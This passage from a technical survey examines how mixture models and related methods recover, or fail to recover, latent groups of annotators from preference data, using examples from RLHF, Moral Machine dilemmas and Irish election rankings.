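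Even when the theorem applies, surplus components may still hold a few annotators in a finite sample. Van Havre and colleagues therefore set $\alpha$ very close to zero, so that surplus components empty completely. But this also isolates the modes, and an ordinary sampler gets trapped in one of them. To avoid this, they run parallel chains with values of $\alpha$ from 30 down to nearly zero and let neighbouring chains exchange states. Components merge and move easily in the chains with large $\alpha$, which helps the chain with the smallest $\alpha$ reach other modes. Their software handles only mixtures of one-dimensional normal distributions, so preference data would need a new implementation.

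### Choosing the number by prediction or a penalty

Researchers often fit models with different numbers of components and keep the model that best predicts held-out choices. This selects a number of components that predicts well, which may differ from the number of groups. If annotators' preferences vary continuously, five components may predict better than two only because they approximate that variation more closely.

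In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this kind of prediction on repeated choices by seven language models. They held out all comparisons for a fifth of the item pairs at a time. A mixture with up to five components matched or beat a single Bradley-Terry ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and on questions about which isotope has the longer half-life. The half-life questions have correct answers, and Chawla and colleagues attribute the components found on them to persistent errors about particular items. Consistent mistakes, as well as different values, can therefore make a mixture predict better.

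An information criterion replaces the unseen choices with a penalty for extra parameters. Two common ones, both of which a researcher tries to minimise, are

$$\text{AIC} = -2\log L + 2p, \qquad \text{BIC} = -2\log L + p\log n$$

where $L$ is the maximised likelihood, $p$ the number of parameters and $n$ the sample size. Adding a component to a Bradley-Terry mixture over five responses adds five parameters, four rewards and a weight. Under AIC, the log-likelihood must rise by more than 5 to justify the addition. Under BIC with 1,000 annotators, it must rise by more than 17.3. If each annotator gave 20 answers and the researcher counts answers instead of people, the requirement becomes 24.8, so the choice of $n$ can change the number of components.

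These penalties also lack their usual theoretical justification here. Van Havre and colleagues note that when a mixture has surplus components, many parameter values describe the same distribution, which violates the regularity conditions behind likelihood-based criteria.

### Dirichlet process mixtures

A Dirichlet process mixture avoids choosing a number in advance by allowing infinitely many components. Researchers then count the occupied components, those with at least one member in the data. In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, Miller and Harrison (2013) proved that this count is unreliable as an estimate of the number of components. If the data come from a mixture of $t$ components and $T_n$ is the number occupied in the fit to $n$ observations, then with probability 1

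$$\limsup_{n\to\infty} P(T_n = t \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) < 1$$

So the posterior probability of the right number does not converge to 1, even with unlimited data and components of the right shape. The theorem covers many continuous distributions and essentially all discrete ones, including those over patterns of yes-or-no answers. It assumes a fixed concentration parameter, which controls how readily the process creates new components.

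The cause is how the prior distributes annotators among the occupied components. With a concentration parameter of 1 and two occupied components, the prior probability of sizes $a_1$ and $a_2$ is proportional to $1/(a_1 a_2)$. For 1,000 annotators, a split of 1 and 999 is therefore about 250 times as probable as an even split. Moving one annotator into a separate component lowers the prior probability only slightly, and any of the 1,000 annotators could be the one moved. Unless the likelihood falls sharply, solutions with an extra component keep a substantial share of the posterior.

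The extra components are usually tiny. When Miller and Harrison simulated data from four components, a typical draw had four large components and two very small ones. Researchers often ignore the small ones, but Miller and Harrison left open whether doing so gives the right number of components in the limit. With preference data, ignoring small components could also remove a real minority group of annotators.

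### A prior on the number itself

A mixture of finite mixtures puts a prior on the number of components $K$. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) cites a 1994 proof by Agostino Nobile that the posterior on $K$ converges to the true number if the mixture is identifiable and the component distribution is continuous and correctly specified.

Mixture models of preference data may be identifiable only up to some maximum number of components, as Miller and Harrison point out for data with a finite set of possible answers. A prior on $K$ therefore couldn't settle the number of classes in the earlier example, where a two-class and a three-class population gave identical data.

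Pearce and Erosheva (2023), in *Modeling Preferences*, used a mixture of finite mixtures for people who both rank and rate items. They distinguish the number of components in the model, $K$, from the number to which anyone in the sample belongs, $K^+$. In data from 17 reviewers of grant proposals, they found strong evidence for $K^+ = 2$. But one component contained 16 reviewers and the other only one, with very uncertain preferences, so the result identifies an unusual reviewer rather than a second group.

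Their other dataset contained the sushi preferences of 5,000 Japanese adults. The prior on $K$ had a mean of 8, and the posterior strongly favoured eight occupied components. With so many people, this match may be a coincidence, and refitting with prior means of 4 and 15 would test that directly. The components also differ greatly in how consistent their members are. When two kinds of sushi differ by 0.1 on the model's 0-to-1 quality scale, members of the second-largest component rank the better one higher 82% of the time, compared with only 57% in the smallest component. Some of the smaller components may therefore reflect diffuse variation instead of a distinct taste.

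### When the components have the wrong shape

All these guarantees about the number of groups assume that the model describes each group's answers correctly. Real groups are unlikely to fit a Bradley-Terry component exactly, for example because some members grow careless towards the end of a session. One component can't reproduce this variation, but several components for the same group can approximate it more closely.

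With enough data, these small improvements justify an extra component. Suppose the component raises the log-likelihood by 0.01 per annotator and adds five parameters. With 1,000 annotators the total gain is 10, below the BIC penalty of 17.3. With 2,000 the gain is 20 and the penalty is 19, so BIC selects the larger model. The gain grows in proportion to the number of annotators, while the penalty grows only with its logarithm. A Bayesian posterior on the number of components behaves similarly.

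Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that this can continue without end. Their theorem has these conditions:

- No finite mixture of the model's components matches the true distribution exactly.
- Finite mixtures can approximate it as closely as desired, and the prior gives positive probability to every degree of closeness.
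- The component distributions change continuously with their parameters, and mixtures of them are identifiable.
- If a component's parameters become extreme, its distribution becomes arbitrarily flat or arbitrarily peaked.

The posterior probability of every fixed number of components then converges to zero. In simulations with two normal components, contaminating 1% of the data with a different distribution was enough to make the estimated number of components rise with the sample size. On measurements of gene activity in mouse brain cells, the estimate matched the accepted number of cell types with 100 cells but exceeded it with larger samples.

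An upper limit on $K$ doesn't solve the problem. Under similar conditions, Cai and colleagues proved that the posterior concentrates on the limit itself. When they allowed at most six components for data from two groups with the wrong shape, the posterior settled on six. An estimate close to the limit is therefore a warning sign. Chawla and colleagues allowed five components and measured their effective number as

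$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k\Big)$$

which equals 5 when all five have the same weight. One language model's choices in moral dilemmas gave 4.89. Only a fit with a higher limit could show whether the number would stop there.

The theorem doesn't apply literally to a fixed questionnaire. If there are $M$ possible patterns of answers, any mixture can be rewritten with at most $M$ components, so the number of components need not grow forever. But 20 yes-or-no questions have more than a million patterns, so this limit is too high to help much in practice.

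### Testing whether a grouping is stable

Running the fit from many starting points can reveal both separate modes and ridges. Random starts can all miss a narrow mode, so the starting points need to differ in substance, with some runs starting from a division by caution and others from a division by length. Random starts also can't show whether a different sample would favour a different grouping, so researchers should refit the model to random halves of the annotators and compare the components.

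Comparing groupings requires an index that does not depend on how the groups are labeled. The Rand index is the share of annotator pairs that both groupings put together or both put apart. Its adjusted version is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For 100 annotators in the earlier example, comparing the grouping by caution with the grouping by length gives a Rand index of 0.49 and an adjusted index of −0.01.

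The adjustment matters most for small groups. If two chains each place 5 of 100 annotators in a minority group, but the two groups share no members, the unadjusted index is still 0.82, while the adjusted index is −0.05.

Some common checks are label-invariant but don't compare the groupings. Pearce and Erosheva inspect the number of occupied components and the ordered weights over each chain. Chawla and colleagues check the convergence of the weights and of the share of random choices in each component, and four of their 29 fits failed their criteria. In the caution and length example, both modes have two components with equal weights, so chains could pass either check while dividing the annotators differently. A high adjusted Rand index, like an R-hat close to 1, is also weak evidence of convergence if all the chains started in the same place.

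Refitting the model with different priors tests for ridges in the posterior and surplus components. A researcher can vary the expected number of components, the prior on the weights and, where the model includes them, the expected share of indifferent annotators. If the minority's estimated size changes with the prior, the data have not determined it. But a result that holds under every prior tried may still be wrong if all the fits use the same unsuitable component shape.

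Fitting the model with $K-1$ and $K+1$ components shows whether each group depends on the choice of $K$. A group that keeps the same members across these fits is more credible than one that disappears or splits into stronger and weaker versions of the same preference. Trying a wider range is safer, because in the caution and length example, a researcher who tried only two and three components could miss the four groups. Groups can also pass this test when the population is continuous, since cutting a spectrum into one more piece may leave some of the existing pieces almost unchanged.

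Fitting the model to samples of increasing size helps detect a wrong component shape. Larger samples may produce more components because the shape is wrong or because small groups are easier to detect with more data. The wrong shape is more likely if the new components are mostly milder or stronger versions of existing ones.

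## Tests on data where the true groups are known

Refitting a mixture shows whether different runs or samples agree, but they may all agree on the wrong groups. A stricter check is to simulate choices by annotators who have each been assigned to a group, fit a mixture to those choices without using the group labels, and compare the fitted components with the true groups.

### How EM-DPO works

Chidambaram and colleagues ran such tests on EM-DPO, their combination of expectation-maximisation with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It uses the language model's own probabilities to define the reward:

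$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before DPO training, and $\beta$ is a fixed scale. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model with this reward makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

In EM-DPO, each component is a separate language model:

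1. Make $K$ copies of a language model and give them equal mixing weights.
2. Sort the annotators into provisional clusters with a simple clustering algorithm, so that the copies start differently.
3. Run expectation-maximisation for several rounds (five in the experiments), using DPO to train each copy on everyone's comparisons, weighted by the annotators' membership probabilities.

Without the provisional clusters, the copies would start out identical and make identical predictions. Every membership probability would be $1/K$, so all copies would receive the same training and never separate. But using provisional clusters makes the result depend on them, and Chidambaram and colleagues list sensitivity to initialisation as a limitation.

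### One answer per person

The personality simulation described earlier gave each user a single choice between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". Each phrase had a score on one of five personality traits, and a personality was a set of weights on these traits. The first personality valued openness and extraversion and disliked neuroticism, the second was its exact opposite, and the third valued conscientiousness and agreeableness. Chidambaram and colleagues also ran a version in which users chose among three phrases. The table shows how often each method predicted the users' choices:

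| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models trained with true labels | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

With two-way choices, EM-DPO was no better overall than a single model. Three-way choices raised accuracy for the opposed personalities by 6.9 and 3.4 points, which fits the explanation that opposite values no longer cancel. A choice among three phrases also contains more information, which might have improved every prediction, but accuracy for the third personality fell slightly.

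The evidence is modest, however. Chidambaram and colleagues list 256 evaluation examples. If each personality had that many, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 3 points, and neither gain would be conclusive alone. Accuracy for both opposed personalities also remained about 18 points below accuracy with true labels, even though three-way choices can in principle identify the distribution of preferences.

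### Thirty-two answers per person

In the second test, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, using opinion polls from each country. For example, a simulated Mexican had an 84% chance of supporting the use of the army against drug traffickers, a 13% chance of opposing it, and a 3% chance of declining to answer or not knowing. The simulation then picked one of the other answers at random as the rejected response. The training data had 1,500 simulated users with 32 questions each.

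People are much easier to sort into groups when each person gives more answers. Suppose two groups of equal size choose response 1 with probabilities of 60% and 40% on every question. Someone who knew these probabilities could sort 60% of people correctly from one answer each and about 87% from 32.

EM-DPO's predictions came close to those of models trained with the true countries:

| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan | Average |
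|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 73.0% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% | 73.5% |
| Separate models trained with true labels | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% | 74.0% |

This isn't strong evidence that EM-DPO found the countries, because a single model for everyone was also within a point of the true-label average. Knowing the country helped little with these predictions. One likely reason is that the rejected answer was picked at random and was often unpopular in every country, so a model could get many comparisons right just by learning that few people answer "don't know".

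EM-DPO produced larger reward margins (gaps between the rewards of preferred and rejected answers) than the models with true labels. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it found structure within countries, but the simulation drew everyone's answers from their country's overall distribution, so there were no smaller groups to find. The larger margins may instead come from differences in training, which can widen a model's margins without making it rank more answers correctly.

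The scoring method also limits what both tests show about the groups. For each true group, Chidambaram and colleagues picked the fitted model with the largest average reward margin on that group's evaluation data. This score doesn't depend on how the fitted models are numbered, but several groups can share the same best model, and the score doesn't measure how many people the method sorted correctly. Picking the best of several models on the evaluation data also raises scores slightly. With 256 examples, the best of four models that guess at random would get about 53% right on average.

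The tests also did not recover the number of groups. Chidambaram and colleagues used four components in both tests, although the first had only three personalities. They chose four because reward margins on validation data peaked there or rose only slightly with more components. Accuracy showed no clear trend.

### Recovery from longer rankings

Li and colleagues measured how often a fitted mixture assigned rankings to the right group. In their simulation, each response was a list of integers, one for each group, and each group ranked responses by its own integer, from highest to lowest. Given the responses [3, 1, 2] and [2, 3, 1], group 1 preferred the first because 3 is greater than 2, and group 2 preferred the second because 3 is greater than 1. They varied the number of groups from two to four and the number of responses in each ranking from two to eight.

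Training on pairwise comparisons gave close to random assignments of annotators to groups when there were three or four groups, even with as many as 100,000 comparisons. It only partially recovered the groups when there were two. Training on longer rankings gave much better assignments.

Some of these errors were unavoidable. Even someone who knew each group's preferences exactly could not always tell which group had produced a short ranking, because several groups may order the same responses in the same way. If the groups are equally common and the integers are independent and never tied, the best possible accuracy is:

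| Groups | Random guessing | Best possible from a pair | From three responses | From four responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 92% | 98% |
| 3 | 33% | 58% | 84% | 96% |
| 4 | 25% | 47% | 78% | 94% |

Partial recovery of two groups from pairs is therefore not evidence that the fit failed. But for three and four groups, the assignments were near random, well below the 58% and 47% that were possible, so the fit did not recover those groups.

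Li and colleagues attribute this failure to non-identifiability. The theorem they cite proves only that some mixtures can't be recovered from short rankings, so this one might still be recoverable. If the integers were replaced by Gaussian scores, the theorem of Chen and colleagues would apply, because the groups make no errors and no two have equal or opposite values. Pairwise comparisons would then determine all the groups, provided each group's reward is a weighted sum of the scores. A language model can represent other rewards too, so the theorem doesn't settle whether the groups are identifiable here, but the failure may come from the fitting algorithm instead of the data.

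### MoPLEx on written responses

MoPLEx, the method of Li and colleagues, fits a mixture of Plackett-Luce models in three stages. It first generates extra responses to each prompt and places them below the ones that people ranked. It then alternates between computing each ranking's membership probabilities and training one set of model weights per component. To save computation, it calculates exact rewards for only a few "anchor" responses and uses linear approximation to estimate the rest. MoPLEx assigns membership probabilities to rankings rather than people, so two rankings by the same person can fall into different components.

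Li and colleagues tested MoPLEx on two datasets with known groups. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, ranked separately by helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Li and colleagues treated each criterion as a group and kept only cases where the criteria gave different rankings. They also took 12 demographic profiles from the Persona dataset, which has pairwise comparisons. They matched components to groups to give the highest accuracy.

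| Method | UltraFeedback, 4 groups | Persona, 12 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Three mixtures of Bradley-Terry models, including EM-DPO | 26.6% to 27.2% | 18.3% to 19.6% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |

The Bradley-Terry mixtures showed almost no ability to sort rankings by group. Their scores on Persona are above the 8% expected from random guessing among 12 groups, but the matching step picks the most favourable numbering of the groups after the fact. By a rough calculation based on the sizes of the test sets, random assignments would score about 18% on Persona and 29% on UltraFeedback after this step.

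MoPLEx's score of 57% on Persona is too high to come from preferences alone. A pairwise choice has only two possible outcomes. If all 12 profiles judged the same kinds of pairs, a method could at best assign each outcome to a different profile, and would be right at most 2 times in 12, or 17%, apart from small effects of matching and unequal group sizes. MoPLEx must therefore have used differences between the profiles' prompts or responses. Its components may partly reflect the text in each profile's comparisons rather than the profile's preferences.

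MoPLEx also predicted the order of UltraFeedback responses better than the other mixtures (75.0% accuracy, against 57.7% to 60.6%). The method uses a test ranking to select a component and then uses that component to predict the same ranking, so these accuracies don't measure how well it would predict unseen choices. Using longer rankings instead of pairs explains only a small part of the advantage, because accuracy was still 71.6% when Li and colleagues split the rankings into pairs but kept the rest of MoPLEx.

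### Generated responses: information or assumption?

The extra responses add no information from annotators, although Li and colleagues present them as a way to make mixtures identifiable. MoPLEx ranks them last for every annotator, so two populations that produce the same distribution of human rankings also produce the same distribution of extended rankings.

The extended model may still favour one mixture over another because of its ranking formula and the assumption that every annotator would rank the generated responses last. Asking annotators to rank the new responses would provide actual information, since different groups could rank them differently.

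The assumption may improve prediction without helping to identify groups. On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 70.7% when Li and colleagues removed the generated responses. Each extended ranking gives the model extra examples of better and worse text, which could improve the rewards in all components.

The effect of adding more responses on Persona also doesn't closely follow the identifiability theorem. With 12 components, the theorem requires at least 12 generated responses, or 14 in total including the original pair. Here is the ranking accuracy for different totals:

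| Responses per ranking | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| 12 | 59.6% |
| 20 | 65.1% |
| 26 | 76.4% |
| 32 | 76.8% |

The biggest gain came between 20 and 26 responses, well above the theorem's minimum. This suggests that something other than identifiability causes much of the improvement. The result is still consistent with the theorem, which assumes unlimited data.

### One reward for two opposed groups

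*Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) simulated two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes to study what happens without a mixture. A single Bradley-Terry reward fitted to the groups' pooled choices gave every attribute a weight close to zero. The mean squared error was 0.008 for the pooled preferences but 0.06 to 0.07 within the groups. If these are errors in choice probabilities, the typical error within a group was about 25 percentage points, such as predicting 50% when the true figure is 75%.

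A second simulation varied how much the groups differed. As the measure of diversity rose from 0 to 3, the ratio of within-group error to aggregate error rose from 1.08 to 4.32. A developer who checks only the aggregate error could therefore overlook growing conflict between the groups.

The paper also argues that aggregate pairwise data can't identify both the composition of the groups and their preferences, however large the sample. This is true when the groups are exactly opposed, as the cancellation argument shows. But Zhang and colleagues proved that most mixtures of two Bradley-Terry components are identifiable when there are at least five shared items. The simulations don't show which case applies, because a single reward would fail to describe two groups even if a mixture could recover them.

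*Position* proposes that papers on alignment with diverse preferences disclose four things:

- the composition of the subgroups
- the posterior for preferences within each subgroup
- the size of the identification gap
- how the results change with the prior on the mixture

The last two would have exposed the problem in the earlier ridge example. Disclosing the composition is harder when the groups are latent, because a researcher may have only the fitted mixing weights to report.

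### When a model ignores who is answering

Some methods describe each user by a continuous vector instead of assigning them to a component. In variational preference learning (VPL), an encoder network maps the comparisons $D_h$ made by user $h$ to a normal distribution $q(z \mid D_h)$ over a vector $z$. A decoder network then computes that user's rewards from $z$ and the text. If the method finds groups, users from the same group should have similar vectors.

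Training maximises

$$E_{z \sim q(z \mid D_h)}\big[\log P(\text{choices} \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

averaged over users. The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second penalises distributions that differ from a standard normal prior $p(z)$. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty can make the model ignore individual differences. If the encoder assigns every user the prior distribution, the penalty is zero, but $z$ contains no information about any user. The decoder can still predict many choices from the prompt and responses alone. Training may therefore settle on a single reward for everyone, even though the data show which answers came from the same user. Kim and Kim (2026) found this failure, known as posterior collapse, in VPL (*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning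 from Human Feedback*).

They diagnosed collapse by reversing all of a user's choices. In a model that had not collapsed, the mean of $z$ changed sign while its variance stayed about the same. In a collapsed model, neither changed, so the encoder mapped users with opposite preferences to the same distribution over $z$.

Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), has three parts:

- A training penalty encourages the mean of $z$ to change sign, and its variance to stay the same, when a user's choices are reversed.
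- A more flexible transformation of $z$ allows shapes other than a normal distribution. It handles information that reverses with the choices separately from information that doesn't.
- The decoder adjusts how strongly $z$ affects the reward, so that unclear information about a user has less influence.

Kim and Kim tested SPL on artificial users who judged UltraFeedback responses by one criterion each. Two datasets had two and four types of user. An "active" dimension of $z$ is one whose mean varies between users by more than a small threshold. The results for the larger of their two language models were:

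| Method | Accuracy, two types | Active dimensions | Accuracy, four types | Active dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 62.6% | – | 57.4% | – |
| VPL | 62.7% | 91% | 57.1% | 0% |
| SPL | 63.7% | 97% | 62.2% | 96% |

With four types, VPL collapsed at every penalty strength that Kim and Kim tried and was about as accurate as a single reward. SPL avoided the collapse and gained nearly 5 points. When the smaller model was given only two to four comparisons per user, SPL's advantage over a single reward shrank to 1.2 points.

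Active dimensions are not enough to show that $z$ is useful. With two types, 91% of VPL's dimensions were active, but VPL predicted no better than a single reward. In SPL, the training penalty encourages $z$ to depend on the choices, so active dimensions are even weaker evidence of groups. The penalty also added little accuracy. With four types, the other two parts of SPL reached 62.1% without it, compared with 62.2% for the full method.

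### Choosing groups that test the method

Simulated groups are easier or harder to recover depending on how different the researcher makes them. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) used 24 artificial datasets, each with three groups, ten annotators and ten rankings per annotator. Assigning each annotator to a group recovered the correct number of groups more often than assigning each ranking separately. Modeling the groups improved the estimated preferences in every setting, but by less when the groups were similar. The data always came from the same kind of model that the researchers fitted, so these results don't test what happens when real annotators violate its assumptions.

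Overall accuracy can also be high when a method misses a small group. If a population consists of groups of 95 and 5 people, a method that puts everyone into one component sorts 95% of them correctly but misses the smaller group entirely. *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data* (2026) therefore scores the smallest group separately. It also varies the separation between groups and the ranking length. It generates eight datasets per condition and fits each from two starting points, which helps distinguish an unusual dataset from a failed fit.

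A simulation without groups is just as informative. A researcher could generate annotators who all share the same values but sometimes click at random, remove the identifiers, and fit two components. If one component looks like a dissenting minority, a similar minority in real anonymous data is no evidence of dissent. Another simulation could give annotators a continuous range of preferences and check whether the method divides them into groups.

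Successful recovery of known groups also makes a negative result on real data more informative. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) notes that such a result could otherwise mean either that stable individual differences are absent or that the method can't find them. But the researcher creates the groups in a simulation, so even perfect recovery is not evidence that real annotators form groups.

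## Mixtures fitted to real human preferences

Real preference data don't include annotators' true group labels, so a researcher must judge a fitted mixture by how well it predicts, whether a different mixture would fit equally well, and whether the components match anything else known about the people. The evidence depends on how much the data record about each person. A mixture fitted to Moral Machine dilemmas uses only vote counts, one fitted to Irish polls uses a ranking from each voter, and recent work on AI responses uses many answers from each person.

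### Moral Machine dilemmas

The Moral Machine experiment asks people what a self-driving car should do when a collision is imminent. Chawla and colleagues mainly studied language models, but they also fitted their mixture to these human choices. They kept dilemmas with one potential victim on each side and treated each combination of pedestrian type and crossing signal as an item. They used 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs.

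Component $k$ gives item $i$ a score $\theta_{ik}$ and has its own noise level $\alpha_k$. The probability that it picks item $i$ over item $j$ is

$$p_{ij}^{(k)} = \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})$$

The choice is a coin toss in a share $\alpha_k$ of comparisons and follows the Bradley-Terry model in the rest. Chawla and colleagues added the coin toss because language models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical situations, or state that they are choosing at random. The "winner" of a comparison is the person sacrificed, so a person with a lower score is more likely to be spared.

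The prior is a Dirichlet process cut off at five components. The first component gets a random fraction of the total weight, the second gets a random fraction of what remains, and so on. With a concentration parameter of 0.5, one of the values used in the simulations, the first component gets 67% of the weight on average. The scores have a normal prior under which the difference between two items' scores has a variance of 1. The prior on each noise level is symmetric around 50%.

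Chawla and colleagues drew samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses the slope of the posterior to make long moves. They ran four chains, each with 6,000 warm-up steps and 4,000 draws. To reduce label switching, they tuned the sampler on one chain and copied its settings to the others. They then aligned the components with the Hungarian algorithm. The model fitted to human data met their convergence criteria.

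They also tested whether the method could recover known components from data simulated with one, two, three or five of them. It usually could, but it failed when many components had highly correlated scores or when the choices were mostly coin tosses. With five components, it estimated the smaller ones less accurately and underestimated the noise levels. They describe recovery as faithful for up to four components, but list no simulations with four. More seriously, the correlation between components ranged only from 0 to 0.8, so the simulations did not systematically test components with opposed values.

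The human data gave three components:

| Weight | Who is protected | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | Children and pregnant women, at the expense of executives and criminals | "Vulnerability-protective" |
| 26% | Law-abiding and high-status people such as doctors and executives, at the expense of children and pregnant women | "Status-protective" |
| 15% | No clear pattern reported | None |

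The first interpretation comes from comparing the human components with Gemma 4 31B, a Google language model whose choices could be fitted with one component. The largest human component ranks the items similarly to Gemma, with a rank correlation of 0.68, while the smallest has a correlation of about zero.

### What the 26% measures

The model draws a component for each comparison, so Chawla and colleagues describe the weights as shares of comparisons. These need not equal shares of people, and the weights therefore don't establish that a quarter of people put status before vulnerability.

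The noise term creates another ambiguity, because when votes are anonymous, those from people with opposite values cancel out and look like coin tosses. A component with 40% coin tosses produces the same votes as one in which 80% of choices follow the ordering and 20% follow its opposite. If the largest human component had that noise level, an opposed minority within it could account for 12% of all comparisons.

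Conversely, if the status-protective ordering were the exact reverse of the vulnerability-protective one and neither had any noise, a single component with a weight of 85% and a noise level of 61% would fit as well as the two. The evidence for a separate status-protective component therefore has to come from pairs that the two orderings don't rank in opposite ways.

No theorem establishes whether these three components are unique. Zhang and colleagues' proof covers only two Bradley-Terry components without noise. Three components with noise have far fewer unknowns (152) than there are vote shares (1,225), but that doesn't prove uniqueness.

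The evidence on prediction comes from language models, not people. Chawla and colleagues say their held-out tests cover all four tasks and all the language models. They list 140 mixture fits, which equals seven language models times four tasks times five folds, so they apparently never tested the human mixture on held-out choices.

Chawla and colleagues' most general test, which does not assume a logistic curve, has the same gap. If people choose A over B and B over C each at least half the time, any single set of scores with independent, identically distributed noise implies that they choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two shares. Chawla and colleagues found more violations of this rule in the language models' choices than chance would produce, but they report no such test for the human votes. Running it on those votes would show whether people's choices need more than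 one ordering.

The human fit therefore doesn't establish any of the three claims about groups. It suggests that a mixture might predict human choices better, and a held-out test on the existing data could check this. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't independently validated their components. They propose studying reasoning traces and internal activations, but these are available only for language models. For people, the obvious next step is to link each person's answers.

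### Voting blocs in an Irish election

Irish voters rank the candidates, so each vote contains several choices by one person, and a mixing weight measures a share of voters. Gormley and Murphy (2007), in *Exploring Voting Blocs within the Irish Electorate*, fitted mixtures of Plackett-Luce models to eight polls from the 1997 presidential campaign. An exit poll of 2,498 voters gave four blocs. The table shows the probability that a member of each bloc ranks a candidate first:

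| Share of voters | Banotti | McAleese | Nally | Roche | Scallon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 27% | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 23% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 14% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The two largest blocs both favour McAleese, but they differ in more than how strongly they support her. The second choice is usually Banotti, the main opposition party's candidate, in the 36% bloc and Scallon, a fellow conservative, in the 27% bloc.

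Zhao and colleagues questioned whether these blocs are unique, but the counterexample behind their negative result doesn't match them. Every component in the counterexample singles out the same candidate, whereas the three blocs here with a clear favourite each favour a different one. Rankings of five candidates also provide 119 independent probabilities for only 19 unknowns. This makes uniqueness plausible but doesn't prove it.

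A partial check is to compute whether every small change in the 19 parameters alters the ranking probabilities. If so, this would rule out a continuous range of equivalent blocs near the published ones, but not a completely different set that gives the same probabilities.

The number of blocs is less certain than their character. Gormley and Murphy chose the number mainly by BIC. When they used cross-validation instead, the best model was always the one with the most components they had fitted, which they attributed to overfitting. But overfitting normally makes held-out votes harder to predict. Another explanation is that real blocs don't follow the Plackett-Luce formula exactly, so extra components keep improving the approximation. If so, the polls support the claim that a mixture predicts better, but not that there are four groups.

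The poll of 2 October shows how a noise component can hide a group. The plain mixture put 60% of voters in a bloc that favoured the best-known candidates and 40% in a component with equal support for all five. Gormley and Murphy (2008), in *A mixture of experts model for rank data*, then reanalysed the same poll with a model in which a voter's characteristics $w_i$ affect the probability $\pi_{ik}$ of belonging to bloc $k$:

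$$\log\frac{\pi_{ik}}{\pi_{i1}} = \beta_{k0} + \beta_{k1} w_{i1} + \dots + \beta_{kL} w_{iL}$$

The best model by BIC used age and satisfaction with the government and had four blocs, one of which favoured the conservative candidates McAleese and Scallon. Gormley and Murphy concluded that the earlier fit had merged these voters and some of Banotti's supporters into the noise component, so some of the people who had looked indifferent apparently had preferences.

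Age can reveal blocs for much the same reason that a third question helps identify two classes, because young and old voters may belong to the same blocs in different proportions. But the extra blocs also depend on more assumptions, including a logistic relationship between age and bloc membership.

Separate samples give some support to the claim that the blocs are kinds of voters. The polls of 23, 25 and 30 October all contain a strong Banotti bloc, a strong McAleese bloc and a larger bloc that supports both candidates. Yet the 22 October poll, which a different company conducted from the 23 October poll, gave only three blocs and no strong McAleese bloc, and the electorate is unlikely to have gained a new group in one day.

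### Per-user rewards for AI responses

Two public datasets of preferences over AI responses include many judgments from each annotator. PRISM has ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and Community Alignment has about 15,000 participants in five countries. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues used both datasets in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* to test whether individual differences help predict choices.

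Their method is not a mixture, but it should detect many of the differences that a mixture would. A pretrained reward model turns each response into a list of 4,096 numbers, $e(x,y)$. The reward for user $u$ is

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

Here the $K$ columns of $V$ are basis directions, $\bar{w}$ contains the weights everyone shares, and $\delta_u$ contains the user's deviations from them. If annotators formed distinct groups, the deviations $V\delta_u$ should cluster around a few values.

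On 200 Community Alignment users, with a median of 225 comparisons each, the fitted model predicted held-out choices about 3 percentage points better than the original reward model. The gain came entirely from the shared weights. The per-user terms changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. Removing the penalty on large deviations did not help, and neither did keeping only users with at least 200 comparisons.

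For 60 new users, the researchers kept the shared parts fixed and fitted only $\delta_u$. This lowered accuracy relative to using the shared weights alone, by 1.2 points with five comparisons per person and by 0.5 points with 50. The shared weights worked as well for these users as for those in the training data. A pooled reward model in *PEBS* also generalized, with 64.0% accuracy on 278 PRISM participants whose answers were not in its training data.

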